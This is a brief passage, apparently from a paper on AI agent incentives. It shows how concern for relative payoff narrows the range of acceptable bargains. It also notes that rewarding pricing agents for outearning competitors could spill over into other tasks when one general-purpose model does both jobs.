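With λ = 0, the two can agree on any division that gives each at least 30. With λ = 0.5, each demands at least 43.3, and with λ = 1 they can agree only on an equal split. Even a small disagreement about what is fair could then start a fight that leaves both worse off.

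A developer could in principle reward pricing agents for how much more they earn than their competitors, and negotiating agents for their own absolute results. This would be safe only if the pricing agents did not also try to outdo others in other work. The risk that they would is greatest when the same general-purpose model does both jobs.
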